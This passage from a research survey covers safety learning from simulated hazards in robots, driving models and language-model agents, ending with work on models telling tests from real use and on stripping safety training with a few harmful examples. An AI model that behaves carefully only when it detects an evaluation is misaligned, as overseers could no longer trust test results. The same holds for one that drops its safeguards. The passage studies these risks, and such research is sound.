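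Quessy and colleagues address this with optimistic forgetting. If the agent's normalized return over the last 25 episodes is below 0.5, the training program deletes those episodes from its memory. The demonstrations then keep more influence, and the safe set still extends toward the goal. With this change, 25 demonstrations were enough in the same task. In a harder version, where the agent controlled its acceleration and had never learned to reach the goal, 125 were enough. The method assumes that some of the demonstrations reach the goal.

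These comparisons measured return, so they don't show whether deleting episodes led to more collisions. The deleted episodes could include real accidents, which Lipton and colleagues would keep forever. Designers could use both remedies if they distinguished failing to reach the goal from getting hurt. An episode in which the delivery robot just moves back and forth in the corridor contains little information about danger, so the program could delete it and still keep every fall.

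### Safe actions that look like unsafe ones

A filter may also be too cautious because it can't tell safe and unsafe situations apart. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) developed a way to measure this in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. They group recorded actions into cells, each containing similar actions in situations that look alike in the filter's internal representation. They then measure the overlap, which is the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one unsafe action.

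Suppose the delivery robot always travels at 1.5 metres per second, and its filter registers distance from the stairs but not water. The filter has 1,000 records of what happened when the robot rolled a little further forward and then braked.

| Distance from the top step after the move | Safe | Unsafe | Filter must |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1.15 m | 400 | 0 | Allow |
| 0.20 to 1.15 m | 500 (dry floor) | 100 (wet floor) | Refuse |

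To block all 100 unsafe moves, the filter has to refuse the whole second row, which includes 500 of the 900 safe moves. The overlap is therefore 56%. If the filter could also detect water, it could split the second row in two, and the overlap would drop to zero. Mootz and colleagues use the same argument to prove that any filter that makes one decision per cell and lets no recorded unsafe action through must refuse at least the overlapping share of safe actions.

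One experiment compared three filters for a simulated ball that had to roll through a maze without touching the walls or a movable block. The overlap was 96–97% for the filter that used an ordinary world model's representation of the camera images, 94–96% for the one that used a world model trained partly on safety labels, and 44–46% for the one that had a separate image encoder trained only on those labels.

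These figures depend on how finely the researchers divide the cells, and a trained filter can make distinctions within a cell. But the ranking did matter when the filters were used. With all three set to let through about 2% of unsafe actions, the separate encoder's filter refused 16% of safe actions, while the others refused 30% and 32%. The ball reached 72% of its reachable goals with the separate encoder, the same as with no filter, but only 39% and 32% with the others. The ordinary world model had discarded the block's position, so its filter could not distinguish a blocked path from a clear one. The ball did touch walls more often with the separate encoder, in 6% of episodes compared with 1% or fewer with the others. These results come from one maze and one basic world model, so the size of the advantage may differ elsewhere.

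### How much hazard data to keep

Some methods store failures only temporarily. *Self-ReSET* (2026) trains language models to recover from the beginnings of unsafe reasoning. When its memory is full, it discards the oldest examples so that the rest match how the model currently reasons. Mani and colleagues also drop data from older policies in some versions of their method.

Which approach is better depends on what the example records. A robot that brakes 1.10 metres from the stairs on the wet floor will fall even if its policy has since changed, so that record stays useful. But if robots on the landing used to fall 40% of the time, that figure reflects how they drove then, and it will exaggerate the danger to a robot that now drives slowly. Even the braking record goes out of date if the robot gets new tires. Designers should keep physical facts about failures while the machine stays the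 same, and update estimates that depend on its behavior.

Mixing hazard data with ordinary data in equal parts, as intrinsic fear does, prevents forgetting but inflates the estimated risk. Suppose one state in 1,000 is dangerous, but half of the training examples are. This multiplies the estimated odds of danger by 999. A state with a true risk of 1% has odds of 1 to 99, so a well-trained fear model would give it odds of about 10 to 1, or a 91% risk. The ranking of states is still correct, but a penalty based on these uncorrected estimates would make the agent avoid places that are nearly always safe. Importance weights can correct the estimates while keeping the rare examples in every batch.

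### How wide to make the margin

A danger zone that is too narrow gives no useful warning. If the delivery robot makes ten decisions a second and drives off the landing at 1.5 metres per second, it covers 15 centimetres per decision. A fear radius of five steps would label only the last 75 centimetres as dangerous, and by then the robot can no longer stop in time on the wet floor. The radius has to be at least eight steps, or 1.20 metres, to include a state from which the robot can still stop.

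In Lipton and colleagues' Cart-Pole experiments, the fear model on bad runs gave its warning exactly five moves before a failure, too late to save the pole, so they widened the radius to 20. On better runs, the model had also given moderate warnings, between 0.1 and 0.5, in mildly dangerous states.

Once a safety margin is wide enough, widening it further hurts performance and may not make the agent any safer. Xu, Liu and colleagues varied the level of predicted danger at which their agent began to receive a heavy penalty. Lowering that level enlarged the penalized area and slowed learning, but beyond a certain point it prevented no more catastrophes. They also varied how far ahead the agent checked for danger, which made little difference once it was far enough. With the receding-horizon critic, longer horizons caught more delayed failures but were harder to learn and could make the robot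 too cautious.

Mootz and colleagues' results show that a filter can refuse far more safe actions when it is set to accept fewer unsafe ones. The table gives the share of safe actions that two of their filters refused at each target rate for accepting unsafe ones.

| Unsafe actions accepted (target) | Safe actions refused, ordinary world model | Safe actions refused, separate encoder |
|---|---|---|
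| 10% | 10.5% | 7.2% |
| 2% | 30.2% | 16.1% |
| 1% | 40.2% | 20.5% |
| 0.2% | 66.8% | 28.0% |

The filter with the separate encoder blocked fewer safe actions at the 0.2% setting than the ordinary filter did at 2%. When failure would be catastrophic and only the strictest setting is acceptable, a filter that can distinguish a wet floor from a dry one is more useful than careful tuning of the margin.

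## Does practice on simulated hazards transfer to real robots and vehicles?

A delivery robot can fall down simulated stairs any number of times, but this practice is useful only if what it learns also applies to real stairs. A simulator can differ from reality in appearance, for instance if real wet tiles reflect the ceiling lights and simulated ones don't. This mainly affects whether the robot recognizes a hazard. The simulator can also differ in dynamics, meaning how the world responds to actions. If its floor has twice the grip of the real one, for example, the robot's predictions will be affected. Finally, the simulator can leave out a hazard, such as a cable stretched across the top step, in which case the robot may have learned nothing about it.

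Narrowing one gap doesn't necessarily narrow the others. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that realistic images can hide errors in cause and effect. It adds that a simulator built from physical equations may come with explicit assumptions about where it is valid, whereas a learned simulator depends on its training data.

### The same lava in a new place

An easier test keeps the appearance, dynamics and hazards the same and only rearranges the scene. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) asked whether agents would avoid dangers they had met in training when placed in new environments. The agents could fail freely during training but had only one attempt at each new environment, where running out of time was acceptable but a catastrophe was not.

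The first environments were five-by-five grids with one goal and one square of lava. In the harder version, the agent saw only the squares around it and uncovered the map as it moved. An ordinary deep Q-network trained on 1,000 grids still walked into the lava in some new ones.

Averaging the value estimates of nine separately trained networks reduced these catastrophes. In one grid, a network acting alone would have stepped left into the lava, but the average of all nine gave another move a higher value. A blocker like the one Saunders and colleagues used also helped. But when trained on more than 100 grids, agents with a blocker reached the goal less often than agents without one, possibly because the blocker also prevented safe moves.

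Neither averaging nor voting made a significant difference in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs toward a coin and jumps over lava. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the reason was the delay between the agent's mistake and its death. In the grids, the agent dies one step after its mistake, but in CoinRun it can't change course in the air, so a bad jump dooms it several steps before it lands in the lava.

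They then tested whether disagreement among five agents could warn a human helper. Disagreement improved predictions of a catastrophe on the next step when the agents had trained on only ten levels, but it helped less with more training levels or for predictions ten steps ahead. A warning one step before the lava would usually come in mid-jump, too late for anyone to act.

These networks were small, and more varied training can help a great deal. Kenton and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which agents generalized perfectly after training on 10,000 similar grids. But their own results show that an agent can learn to avoid a danger in training and still walk into it when the danger is moved to a different square.

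### Pedestrians inserted into real streets

*ReactBench-AD*, a benchmark released in November 2026, narrows the gap in appearance between simulation and reality by inserting simulated hazards into real camera images. The researchers took 4,273 moments from recorded drives, with the car travelling at 5 to 40 kilometres an hour. In each one they drew a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car where the front bumper would be 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds later. They added the object to every relevant camera view and earlier frame. They changed only the pixels of the object and its shadow, so any difference between a model's plans for the original and edited scenes comes from the object.

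They score both plans as if the object were there. The safety gain is

share of safe plans made with the object in view − share of safe plans made without it.

For example, Cercola and colleagues studied a model called Alpamayo 1.5. When a pedestrian stood two seconds ahead, 38.0% of its plans were safe. Without the pedestrian in view, 2.3% would have been safe by luck, so the gain from seeing the pedestrian was 35.7 percentage points.

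The researchers tested six models. Four build on models that process images and language, and the other two, DriveWAM and SimWAM, build on video generators. The table gives the safety gain in percentage points with the object two seconds ahead. They tested each model on scenes from the dataset closest to its training data, so the two Alpamayo models were tested on different scenes from the other four.

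| Model | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 35.1 | 35.7 | 25.7 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 34.1 | 15.9 | 25.2 |
| AutoVLA | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| DriveWAM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| SimWAM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

Four of the six models barely reacted. In 35% of the scenes with a crossing pedestrian, AutoVLA's planned path changed by less than five centimetres on average. When these four models hit something, having it in view had slowed them by less than two kilometres an hour.

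Doomed states don't explain the failures. Some collisions were unavoidable even with hard braking, but only when the object was half a second away, and leaving those cases out hardly changed the results. Unrealistic images are also an unlikely explanation, because an ordinary object detector found 99.3% of the inserted objects. Three of the models also failed with real stopped vehicles in unedited images. Even at 1.5 seconds to impact, braking at 3 m/s² or less would have stopped the car in time, but at most 1% of their plans were safe.

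In most scenes with an inserted pedestrian, the two Alpamayo models mentioned the pedestrian in their written reasoning and wrote that the car should slow down or stop, but most of their plans still led to a collision. The models recognized at similar rates that a pedestrian was standing in the lane, but the car's speed at the end of the four-second plan was 13.0 kilometres an hour lower than in the original plan for Alpamayo 1.5 and only 7.7 lower for Alpamayo 2.

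The researchers then replaced the written reasoning with an instruction to stop immediately. This raised Alpamayo 1.5's share of collision-free plans by 7 to 15 points and changed Alpamayo 2's by less than three points. Both models still collided in most scenes. They also often failed to recognize the danger from stationary cars. One model described the car as stationary in only a third of cases, and the other in only a quarter.

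### Better scores, weaker reactions

The developers of two of the models had released a version from each stage of training, so the researchers could see how reactions changed between stages. The table shows ReCogDrive's safety gains when an object is two seconds ahead and the starting speed is below 20 kilometres an hour.

| Training stage | Ordinary driving score | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
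|---|---|---|---|---|
| General driving tasks | 84.1 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 10.4 |
| Imitating human drivers | 86.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.3 |

With each training stage, ReCogDrive got better at ordinary driving and worse at avoiding hazards. SimWAM showed the same pattern over its two stages. The largest drop in hazard avoidance is hard to interpret because the component that produces ReCogDrive's path also changed between its first two stages. But the overall trend is consistent with a network forgetting accidents when nearly all its recent experience is safe.

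An obvious remedy would be to add the edited hazards to the reinforcement learning stage. ReCogDrive's method draws a group of candidate plans for each scene and rates each plan by

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes plans with a positive rating more likely. If every plan drives into the pedestrian and gets the same reward, all the ratings are zero and the model learns nothing.

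The researchers tried this on 300 hazardous scenes with groups of 32 plans, four times the usual size. Rewards differed within 26.3% of the groups, but only 1.3% of all groups contained a safe plan with an above-average reward. In the other groups with differing rewards, training would not have reinforced a safe plan. The reward came from a simulated drive, which sometimes narrowly missed or only grazed the pedestrian even though the planned path ran straight into them. With stationary cars, rewards never differed within a group, whatever its size.

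If a model brakes hard enough in one plan out of 2,500, a group of 32 plans will include such a plan only about 1.3% of the time. Even though the training data contain plenty of hazards, the model almost never tries the action that would prevent a crash. Practice with danger can therefore fail for lack of exploration even in a simulator, where a crash does no physical damage.

### Teaching a driving model to brake

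Since ReCogDrive would not discover emergency braking by itself, the researchers wrote the correct plans for it. They kept the path that the human driver had taken but changed the speed, so that the car would stop one metre before the object. If v is the car's speed and d the distance to that stopping point, the car brakes at

min{ v² / (2d), 8 m/s² },

where 8 m/s² is a common estimate of the hardest braking a passenger car can manage on a dry road. At 30 kilometres an hour with 10 metres available, the target is 3.5 m/s². With only four metres available, stopping in time would take 8.7 m/s², so the car brakes at the limit and stops 66 centimetres from the object instead of a metre.

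A model trained only on these scenes might learn to brake whenever it notices an artificial object. The researchers therefore made an equal number of benign scenes, in which they placed the same objects about four metres to the side of the car's path and kept the human driver's original plan as the correct answer. Ordinary scenes made up the remaining third of the training data. The researchers trained only the component that produces the path, for 276 steps, and left the vision-language part unchanged.

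| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted pedestrians and cars (safety gain) | 0.5 | 41.4 |
| Inserted animals (safety gain) | 0.1 | 28.1 |
| Real images of stopped vehicles (safe plans) | 6.8% | 54.2% |
| Ordinary driving score | 86.2 | 86.0 |

The model braked for many camels, cows and sheep, although its extra training had included none. It also did not become overly cautious. In the original scenes, without an inserted object, it shortened its plan by a fifth or more in only 0.9% of cases.

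The test on real images is the most important. It used 308 recorded scenes in which the car had almost stopped behind a stationary vehicle. The researchers changed only the motion data, so that the car seemed to be approaching fast enough to hit the vehicle in 0.5 to 2 seconds. Because they didn't edit the images, the model could not have been reacting to signs of image editing.

The 54.2% is more impressive than it looks because a model that only brakes could have scored at most 75%. In the quarter of cases with half a second to impact, stopping in time would have required a deceleration of at least 10 m/s², which is above the researchers' limit.

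These results are the best evidence here that artificial hazards can teach a skill that works on real images. They also suggest that the vision-language part already contained enough information to detect an obstacle, and that the model mainly lacked a reaction to it. The researchers argue that this could make training much easier. Countless situations call for emergency braking, but a model has to learn only a few emergency maneuvers and can rely on its general knowledge to recognize when to use them.

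However, *ReactBench-AD* is an open-loop test, in which the model makes one plan and no vehicle carries it out. A real car would keep revising its plan as it approached the obstacle, so a weak first reaction might grow stronger in time to stop, or too late. The extra training also covered only one model and one kind of situation, a close obstacle in the car's path.

### Crashes written to order

Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration*, generated whole traffic scenes from text descriptions of accidents. Of 53,510 generated scenes, they kept 1,902 in which another vehicle hit the autonomous car and that car had at least one way to avoid the collision. As with Christiano's adversary, the generated scenes were useful only if the learner could avoid the danger.

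The planner learned to predict how safe, comfortable and efficient each of many possible paths would be, so nobody had to specify the correct path. After training on these scenes, its score rose from 0.266 to 0.415 on generated crashes it had not seen. Its score also rose from 0.264 to 0.400 on difficult moments from real driving records, and stayed at 0.83 on ordinary driving.

Some of this improvement came from no longer training the planner to imitate human drivers, rather than from practicing crashes. That change alone raised the first score to 0.336. The difficult moments were ones that the original planner had handled badly, so almost any change might have looked like progress. The planner also received the exact positions of nearby vehicles, which moved along fixed paths whatever it did. The results are encouraging for choosing a safe path, but they don't test whether the planner could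 recognize a dangerous vehicle on camera.

### Reckless driving from a simulator

A world model can also learn dangerous actions from a simulator and what the real world looks like from recordings. Yang and colleagues trained their world model, ReSim, on about 88,000 clips of simulated driving and more than four million clips of real driving. A competent program drove in some of the simulated clips, and the speed and steering were random in others. They mixed the two sources because a world model trained only in simulation handles real streets poorly, since they look so different.

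In ReSim's test of dangerous actions, human judges compared several models' predictions of what would happen if the car took a reckless path. They preferred ReSim's predictions for both realism and accuracy in following the path.

To turn predictions into decisions, the researchers trained another network to score driving videos, using only simulator examples. They built it on a general image model that they left unchanged, which helped it work on real scenes. They then chose 300 difficult recorded scenes in which one of two driving policies failed and the other succeeded. Each policy alone scored about 47 out of 100. Using ReSim's predictions to choose between them raised the score to 74.1, compared with 69.7 for a version of ReSim trained without the simulated clips. Perfect choices would have scored 94.2, so adding the clips closed about 18% of the gap between 69.7 and that maximum.

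The gain is useful but modest, and it may not all come from the reckless driving, since the version without simulated clips also lacked the competent simulated driving. Yang and colleagues leave open how to train a driving agent inside such a model.

### When simulators disagree

Engineers usually prepare for differences between simulated and real dynamics with domain randomization. They train a policy in many versions of a simulator, with different values for quantities such as friction or mass. The policy must keep its average safety cost across these versions within a limit. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this average can underestimate the cost in reality. For example, a policy with a cost of 0 in four versions and 10 in a fifth has an average of 2, which is within a limit of 3. But if the real floor resembles the fifth version, the real cost will be about 10.

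They prove that the real cost is at most the average simulated cost plus an amount that depends on how far the simulated dynamics differ from the real ones in the situations the policy visits. Nobody can measure that difference without real data. SPiDR therefore estimates it from how much the simulators disagree, and replaces the ordinary safety cost c with

c + λ × v,

where v is the variance of the simulators' predictions for the next state and λ sets how cautious the policy should be.

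Suppose the delivery robot brakes as hard as it can from 1.5 metres per second. A tenth of a second later, it is moving at about 0.9 metres per second in a simulator with a dry floor and 1.4 in one with a wet floor. These predictions differ, so hard braking carries a penalty. If the robot slows by only 0.5 metres per second each second, both floors have enough grip and both simulators predict the same speed. The penalty therefore encourages the robot to start braking 2.25 metres before it needs to stop, which works on either floor.

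As and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation, then tested them on a remote-controlled race car (five trials per policy) and a four-legged robot (ten trials per policy). Ordinary domain randomization met the safety limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both machines. Their method stayed within the limit on both. It also earned more reward on the car, because the policy trained with ordinary randomization drove too fast and often overshot its target. On the four-legged robot, the two methods did about equally well at the task. Policies from an earlier robust method, used with its default settings, fell in 88% of their trials on that robot.

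The comparison is convincing, but designers still have to suspect that friction matters. If every version of the simulator has a dry floor, they will all predict similar outcomes for hard braking, so the penalty will be close to zero. As with ActSafe and SOOPER, the guarantee covers only average cost.

### A drone among pillars

Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, followed a policy from one simulator to another and then to a real drone. The drone had to fly between pillars with a radius of 0.7 metres. Because a collision can be over in an instant, they scored each flight by a measure that gives the most weight to the worst moment, rather than by average cost. The measure is the formula for a taste for gambles, with b set to 20 and the cost at each step in place of return. A 300-step flight with a cost of 2 at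 one step and zero at the rest has an average cost of only 0.007, but a score of 1.71 on this measure.

The drone reached its goal in all 10,240 flights in the training simulator, but its center entered a pillar in 0.44% of them. In a harder test with eight pillars closer together, it reached the goal in 99% of flights. In at least 5% of flights, its center went 19 centimetres or more into a pillar, so some flights that reached the goal were unsafe.

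The second simulator, Gazebo, had more detailed physics and used a separate flight controller. Over 100 flights, the drone's deepest intrusion into a pillar averaged 18.8 millimetres, up from 0.1 in the first simulator, and the worst was 97 millimetres. The real drone flew a tenth of the same test cases without intruding. On a separate 12-leg course it reached every goal, but on one leg it went eight centimetres into the space assigned to a pillar. Since the calculation treats the drone as a single point, a solid pillar filling that space would have caused a crash.

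Tan and colleagues suggest making the pillars larger in the policy's calculations, which would probably compensate for errors of this size. Their test did not measure whether the drone could recognize pillars, because the policy was given the pillars' positions and an external tracking system helped locate the drone.

### Which gaps the tests crossed

| Work | Appearance | Dynamics | Unfamiliar hazards |
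|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Unchanged | Unchanged | Same lava, new layouts |
| Fine-tuned model in *ReactBench-AD* | From edited images to real ones | No vehicle carried out the plans | Animals |
| Generated crashes (Wang and colleagues) | No images | Simulated driving only | Difficult moments from real drives |
| ReSim (Yang and colleagues) | From partly simulated video to real scenes | Predictions on video only | Reckless paths in real scenes |
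| SPiDR (As and colleagues) | Images only in a simulated task | Real car and four-legged robot | None |
| Drone among pillars (Tan and colleagues) | Positions supplied | Second simulator and real drone | More pillars, in simulation only |

None of these tests crossed all three gaps at once. In the tests with real images, the trained system did not control a vehicle. The pedestrian-dummy test, for example, used a real van and real cameras, but a person drove. The tests with real machines did not require the policy to recognize a hazard on camera. The crash-trained drone did not face the problem because no simulator was used.

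An agent that handles each gap separately may still fail when it faces both at once. ReCogDrive learned to plan for braking at up to 8 m/s², which stops a car travelling at 30 kilometres an hour in 4.3 metres. On a wet road that allows only half that braking, the car would need 8.7 metres, so it could hit a real pedestrian even after recognizing them and planning to stop in time.

The evidence is weakest for hazards missing from the simulator. An animal in the road is a new object, but the car should respond to it as it would to a pedestrian. None of these tests measures whether practice with obstacles prepares a car for a hazard that requires a different response, such as ice.

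### How much a few clean trials can prove

If a machine completes n independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is roughly 3/n when n is large. *ReactBench-AD* uses this kind of calculation to check its own images. The researchers inspected 100 edited views, found no object wrongly drawn in front of or behind another, and concluded that fewer than 3% contained such an error.

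Ten flights without a failure, as in the first part of the real drone test, are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 26%. One failure in 12 legs is consistent with a rate of up to 34%. Even 300 trials without a failure, far more than either study ran on a real machine, would be consistent with a rate of about 1%. A delivery robot that crosses a landing 20 times a day and falls on 1% of crossings would fall every five days on average.

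The trials also have to resemble the conditions in which the machine will work. Testers learn almost nothing about how it will handle a wet landing by watching it cross the same dry one a thousand times.

A few trials are much better at exposing a bad policy than at proving a good one safe. If a policy fails half the time, five trials have a 97% chance of including at least one failure. A handful of runs was therefore enough to show that a policy could meet its safety limit in simulation but violate it on a real robot.

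A few real trials can also show whether the simulator is accurate. The drone's safety score, where lower is better, averaged 0.86 in Gazebo and 0.84 in the real flights. This agreement gives engineers some reason to trust Gazebo's estimates for similar flights, which they can simulate thousands of times. But the averages could match even if the worst flights, the ones that end in accidents, differ.

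## Do language models learn caution from harmful text and simulated accidents?

A language-model agent consists of a language model, which is a neural network trained to predict text, and tools that the model operates by writing commands. Such an agent can delete the wrong files or pay the wrong person. Suppose a user says that a disk is almost full and asks the agent to free as much space as possible. The request is legitimate, but the agent may delete something the user needs. The loss is permanent unless there is a recent backup, in which case the deletion is a near miss.

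A language model agent can encounter danger in two ways before anyone uses it. During pretraining, when the model learns to predict a huge collection of text, it can read about harm. Later, it can practice with simulated tools, where a wrong command deletes imaginary files or spends imaginary money.

### Adding toxic text to the training data

Developers often filter hateful and abusive text out of pretraining data so that the model won't imitate it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately added such text. They trained copies of a small model, with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points.

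They expected the extra posts to give the model a clearer internal representation of toxicity. A language model represents many concepts as directions in a space of numbers, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. If v_i is the direction of concept i, with length 1, its entanglement is

max |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j.

If the directions for toxicity and medical terms have an entanglement of 0.9, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also pushes it 0.9 units along the medical direction, which could damage its answers about medicine. In a toy network with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a rare concept became less entangled as its share of the training data grew.

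The researchers tested how well a simple classifier could detect toxic text from each small part of the language model. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher with 25% toxic data than with none, but more parts gave high accuracy. These are the parts that matter for steering, which shifts the model's internal state away from toxicity while it writes.

The table compares models trained on no toxic data with models trained on 10% toxic data. An automated tool scored their responses to two sets of prompts for toxicity, from 0 to 100. The loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text.

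| Toxic data | Steering | ToxiGen prompts | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| None | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| None | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic without steering. Steering made it much less toxic on the ToxiGen prompts, even compared with a clean-data model that had a similar loss. On the other prompts, most of this advantage disappears when the losses are similar. For example, medium steering of the 10% model gave a toxicity of 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, and strong steering of the clean model gave 13.3 at 2.88.

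Toxicity after steering was lowest with 10% toxic data and rose with more, though it stayed below that of the steered clean-data model. The researchers also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better of two responses. On the ToxiGen prompts, toxicity after DPO fell from 38.9 with no toxic data to 26.9 with 15%, then rose to 29.3 with 20%.

This is good evidence that exposure can help a model recognize harmful language. But exposure alone didn't make the model cautious, since it improved only when the researchers added a reaction through steering or further training. Similarly, some driving models recognized a pedestrian but still planned to drive on.

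### The argument for filtering

Anyone with a copy of a model's parameters can switch off the steering, and the 10% model is then more toxic than one trained on filtered data. Further training is also easy to undo. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) cites several experiments in which researchers removed a model's safety training with a small number of harmful examples. If developers filter harmful material out of the pretraining data, an attacker has to supply it instead of just uncovering what the model already learned.

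This argument is stronger for dangerous knowledge than for abusive language. A model that has never read instructions for making a weapon can't repeat them, although it might work them out from related knowledge or find them with a search tool. A model needs much less information to recognize a dangerous request. Developers could therefore remove the instructions and keep general descriptions of the harm, but the experiment with 4chan posts didn't test this approach.

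Li and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Shayne Longpre and colleagues in which filtering out toxic text made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions on most subjects. Li and colleagues describe their own results as a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic data, but that conclusion is too strong to draw from one small model, one forum and two training runs at each level.

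### Practice with emulated tools

ToolEmu, a test with 144 tasks that uses no real files, lets an agent practice deciding whether to delete one. Reading about deleted files doesn't provide this practice. One language model acts as the agent, and a second, the emulator, writes what each tool would have returned. A third scores the finished run from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of the diabetes drug metformin but doesn't give the new dose.

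Plaut, who also worked on the proofs about asking a mentor for help, tested open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models usually acted at the first opportunity. One guessed a new dose of metformin, but after safety training it asked the user for the dose.

Plaut collected 3,888 recorded runs by 27 models on these tasks and paired good runs with bad ones. He used DPO to train four models on half the tasks, then tested them on the other half. The models therefore learned mainly from other models' emulated accidents. One model scored the training runs and a different one scored the tests, so the agents couldn't succeed just by matching one scorer's judgments.

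He then trained the safer models again, this time only for helpfulness, and measured how much of the safety gain persisted:

(safety after both − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only).

For example, if a model's safety score was 1.50 after helpfulness training only, 2.50 after safety training only and 2.34 after both, persistence would be (2.34 − 1.50) / (2.50 − 1.50), or 84%. The actual average across the four models was also 84%, at both training strengths tested. Persistence is measured against a model trained only for helpfulness, so the figure doesn't mean that the models kept 84% of their improvement over the original versions.

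The result is encouraging because agents in other experiments forgot hazards once they stopped meeting them. Plaut suggests that the safe behavior may also have been close to the most helpful behavior available nearby. A less interesting explanation he mentions is that his helpfulness training may not have been very effective. That would also fit the results of the reverse order, where safety training came second and erased nearly all of the advantage from earlier helpfulness training.

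Safer models were also less helpful. Across all the training methods, a linear fit between the changes in safety and helpfulness explained 77% of the variation. Even training for both at once only moved the models along the same line. Yet some recorded runs scored well on both, typically because the agent looked up the missing information before it acted. The models had these examples but mostly didn't learn to imitate them, perhaps because the combined training had far fewer suitable pairs.

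All the training and test runs used the same emulator, so the test shows that caution carried over to new tasks, but not that it would carry over to real tools. A real medical records system might reject a command that the emulator accepts, or make a change that nobody can reverse.

### Agents that remember only successes

Some agents continue to learn after training by keeping notes on completed tasks. Before a new task, the agent adds the most relevant notes to its instructions, while the model's parameters stay the same. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models notes from harmless tasks only, then tested how often they carried out harmful requests.

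All seven models became less safe on all three tests when they had notes. On the web browsing test, GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful requests without notes and 50% with them. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share rose from 17% to 23%. The notes described how to complete tasks, and none included a reason to stop.

Longer instructions alone can change how a model behaves, so the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 51% of harmful requests with the notes and 38% with the extra instructions. The content of the notes therefore caused most of the change.

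Part of the increase reflects better skills rather than less caution. The researchers examined cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In some, the agent had previously failed to carry out the request because its commands were formatted incorrectly, and the notes mainly corrected the format. Such cases made up between 18% and 39% of those examined in a simulated household, depending on the model, but at most 17% in web browsing.

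Zhao and colleagues also let agents collect notes from both harmless and harmful tasks. Notes about refusing harmful requests largely prevented the rise in unsafe behavior, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. Some robots became excessively cautious in the same way after learning from their failures. A driving model avoided this problem when its training included harmless scenes with the same objects beside the road. Notes on harmless requests that look dangerous might also help language-model agents, though the experiment didn't include them.

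### Predicting the next hazardous step

Simulated accidents can also be used to train a separate guardrail, without changing the agent. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *SafeMCP*, put one on the server that supplies an agent's tools. Before each command runs, the guardrail predicts the resulting state and blocks the command if that state is unsafe. It also predicts which tools would be dangerous in the new state and withholds them. In one example, an agent could get a connection working by switching off a firewall. If the guardrail withholds the tool that switches it off, the agent can open only the connection it needs.

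The guardrail first learned to predict what each command would do and which later steps would be unsafe. Its designers made pairs of safe and unsafe runs for this training by changing harmless runs at an important decision. They then trained it to explain its predictions and rewarded it for identifying unsafe states and tools correctly.

Wang and colleagues count a state as unsafe if it is doomed, meaning that every available command is certain to lead to another unsafe state. They conclude that any other state must offer at least one completely safe command, but this holds only if outcomes are certain. If every available command has a 50% chance of causing a disaster, the state isn't doomed by their definition, yet no command is safe.

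On ToolEmu, the guardrail raised GPT-4o's safety rate from 0.42 to 0.99 and lowered its task success rate from 0.25 to 0.22. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, safety rose from 0.63 to 0.94 and success fell from 0.54 to 0.42. On another benchmark, leaving out the practice at prediction raised the agent's score for harmful behavior from 0.19 to 0.26, so the practice contributed to safety. But the guardrail had trained with tools from both benchmarks, and it may do worse with unfamiliar ones.

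Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of transfer in *DreamGuard* by training a predictive guardrail on one benchmark and using it on three others without adjustment. The guardrail stepped in before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs on the original benchmark, but in only 34.8% on a benchmark involving leaked data and stolen passwords. Some of this drop may be unavoidable, because hazards in the new benchmarks often appeared with less warning. But false alarms also rose, from 3.7% of safe runs on the original benchmark to 29.4% on one of the others.

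### Simulated tools that look real

If an agent can tell practice from real work, it may learn to be careful only in practice. Models can easily recognize ordinary tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of conversations and tasks as tests or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from each group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations.

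The OpenAI researchers then tried to make simulated tools more convincing. They used about 120,000 records of employees' work with a coding agent and had a language model imitate the tools' responses. A second model compared a real continuation with a simulated one and had to choose the real one. At first, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. With all the improvements, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

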